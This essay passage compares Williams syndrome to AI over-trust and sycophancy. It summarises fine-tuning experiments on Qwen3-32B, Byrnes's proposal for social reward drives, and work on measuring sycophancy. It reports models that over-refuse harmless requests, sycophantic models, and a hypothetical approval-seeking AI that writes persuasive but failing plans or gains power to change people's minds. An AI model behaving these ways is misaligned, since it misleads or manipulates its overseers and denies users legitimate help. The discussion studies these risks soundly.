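An AI system that manages someone's money or deals with other people on their behalf could also trust too easily. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, studied whether reading about people changes how a model treats them. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on four sets of invented articles, reports and forum posts about how people use chatbots. The four sets covered the same tasks, but the users' main motive was different in each: to help others, to exploit them, to pursue legitimate goals of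 their own, or just to get a task done.

The models then played a trust game. A model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. Models trained on helpful users sent more to strangers than models trained on exploitative users did, and they expected more back.

Before some games, the researchers showed the models a record of how the other player had treated earlier partners. After seeing three exchanges in which the player had returned little, both kinds of model sent nothing. After seeing ten, the models trained on exploitative users still sent almost nothing, but those trained on helpful users sent an average of $4.30.

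Continuing to pay someone with ten bad exchanges on record looks like trust unaffected by experience. Similarly, people with Williams syndrome have been observed to keep seeking contact after others reject them. But three bad exchanges stopped the payments and ten did not, which is odd because more evidence of cheating should reduce trust further. The money may also have been a gift, because models trained on helpful users gave more on average to users of AI assistants even when the other player could return nothing. Kumar and colleagues warn that sending money does not prove misplaced trust.

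The models also didn't always act on their predictions, just as an adult with Williams syndrome can know the rule about strangers but not follow it. When an AI assistant's user had treated ten earlier partners well, both kinds of model predicted that they would get back about $15 if they sent that user everything. But those trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, while those trained on exploitative users sent $3.70.

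Making a model more suspicious does not seem to be a good remedy for too much trust. The models trained on exploitative users inferred bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. They gave less help than the original model with harmless requests but more with malicious ones. They were also the least sycophantic, so a drop in sycophancy does not always mean that a model has become safer.

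The researchers also had groups of five models share a simulated lake, where they could keep fishing for a year only if none of them took too much. One model trained on exploitative users ruined the lake in all 15 groups that included one, while 14 of 15 groups with one model trained on helpful users lasted the year. But when every model in the group had been trained on helpful users, only 6 of 15 groups lasted, compared with all 5 groups of unaltered models. This might mean that a tendency that is useful in one member is harmful when everyone has it. It might also be a side effect of the training, which sometimes left models unable to answer in the format the simulation required.

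Most of the main results also appeared in a second model, but some details of the trust game results did not. In both models, the researchers changed the text about people that the model was given, whereas Williams syndrome begins with a deletion of genes.

### Giving an AI social drives on purpose

Today's language models have no innate drives like those Steven Byrnes describes in people. In 2026 he considered what might happen if engineers built such drives into a future AI that learned as the brain does. The engineers would choose its rewards, and he discusses two candidates. What he calls Sympathy Reward would reward the AI when people felt good, and Approval Reward would reward it when people thought well of it.

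Byrnes worries that an AI with only the first would pursue pleasure ruthlessly, for example by keeping everyone on drugs. An AI that seeks people's approval poses a different risk. Suppose the engineers ask it for a plan to protect the world from other, more dangerous AI systems. If it wants them to be pleased with its answer now, it will write the most convincing plan, which may not be one that works. Experts disagree about this problem, so many of them must already believe in plans that would fail. An AI that wants people to be pleased with it in the long run is more dangerous, because it could gain power over them and change their minds.

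Byrnes would still keep some Approval Reward because he thinks the same drive gives people pride in their own principles. Someone proud of being honest may tell a friend an unwelcome truth and accept that the friend will be annoyed. Byrnes would like an AI to enjoy resolving its own confusion, take pride in understanding things correctly, and share what it finds even when people would rather not hear it. He prefers this plan to the others he has considered, though he expects it to fail.

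Byrnes suggests that engineers could make *F*, the term in his formula for social rewards that separates friends from enemies, positive for everyone, so that the AI would never enjoy anybody's suffering. This resembles Williams syndrome, in which *F* may be unusually high for strangers, if the formula applies to the syndrome. Byrnes thinks the AI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. That seems right, provided it could tell who the bully was. An AI that treated everyone as a friend would need to be very good at judging people's intentions, which many people with Williams syndrome find difficult.

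Byrnes also thinks the strength of a drive matters. Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else if it were strong enough and do nothing if it were weak enough. He infers that some range in between should work, but doesn't know where it lies. His proposal concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built, and he describes his ideas as new and in need of scrutiny.

### How far the analogy goes

Williams syndrome shows that a good tendency can be too strong for the circumstances as well as too weak. OpenAI checked whether users liked its new model, but not whether it was sycophantic. A sycophantic model will score highly on a test that counts only rudeness or unhelpfulness.

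Making AI systems warmer may not help either. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating sycophancy in conversations that have no right answer. Excitement, one of its three parts, was associated with favourable impressions of the AI, but obsequiousness, another part, was not. The researchers also linked sycophancy with empathy, and warn that the qualities that make a chatbot seem understanding may also make it sycophantic. Developers would therefore do better to measure warmth and accuracy separately, and to include test questions where the kindest-sounding answer is wrong.

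The analogy is much weaker as an account of causes. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts human sycophancy, which it describes as deliberate and goal-directed, with AI sycophancy, which arises from a system's design, training data and objectives. The friendliness of people with Williams syndrome fits neither description. A toddler with the syndrome who gazes at an unfamiliar adult is not flattering anyone, and her genetic deletion was present before anyone could reward her for being friendly. GPT-4o, by contrast, became more sycophantic at least partly because its training rewarded replies that users liked.

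A language model has no amygdala that could respond weakly to threatening faces, and no childhood in which a small early difference could shape its later learning, so we can't infer from Williams syndrome that a sycophantic model lacks fear or longs for company. The remedies differ for the same reason. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, and it could change the rewards before training the next version. Nobody can do anything similar for a person, and many people with Williams syndrome might not want it.

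The harm also usually falls on different people. A woman with Williams syndrome who trusts a dishonest friend may lose her savings, so the people around her try to protect her from others. When a chatbot tells a man he was right to stop speaking to his brother, the man and his brother need the protection.
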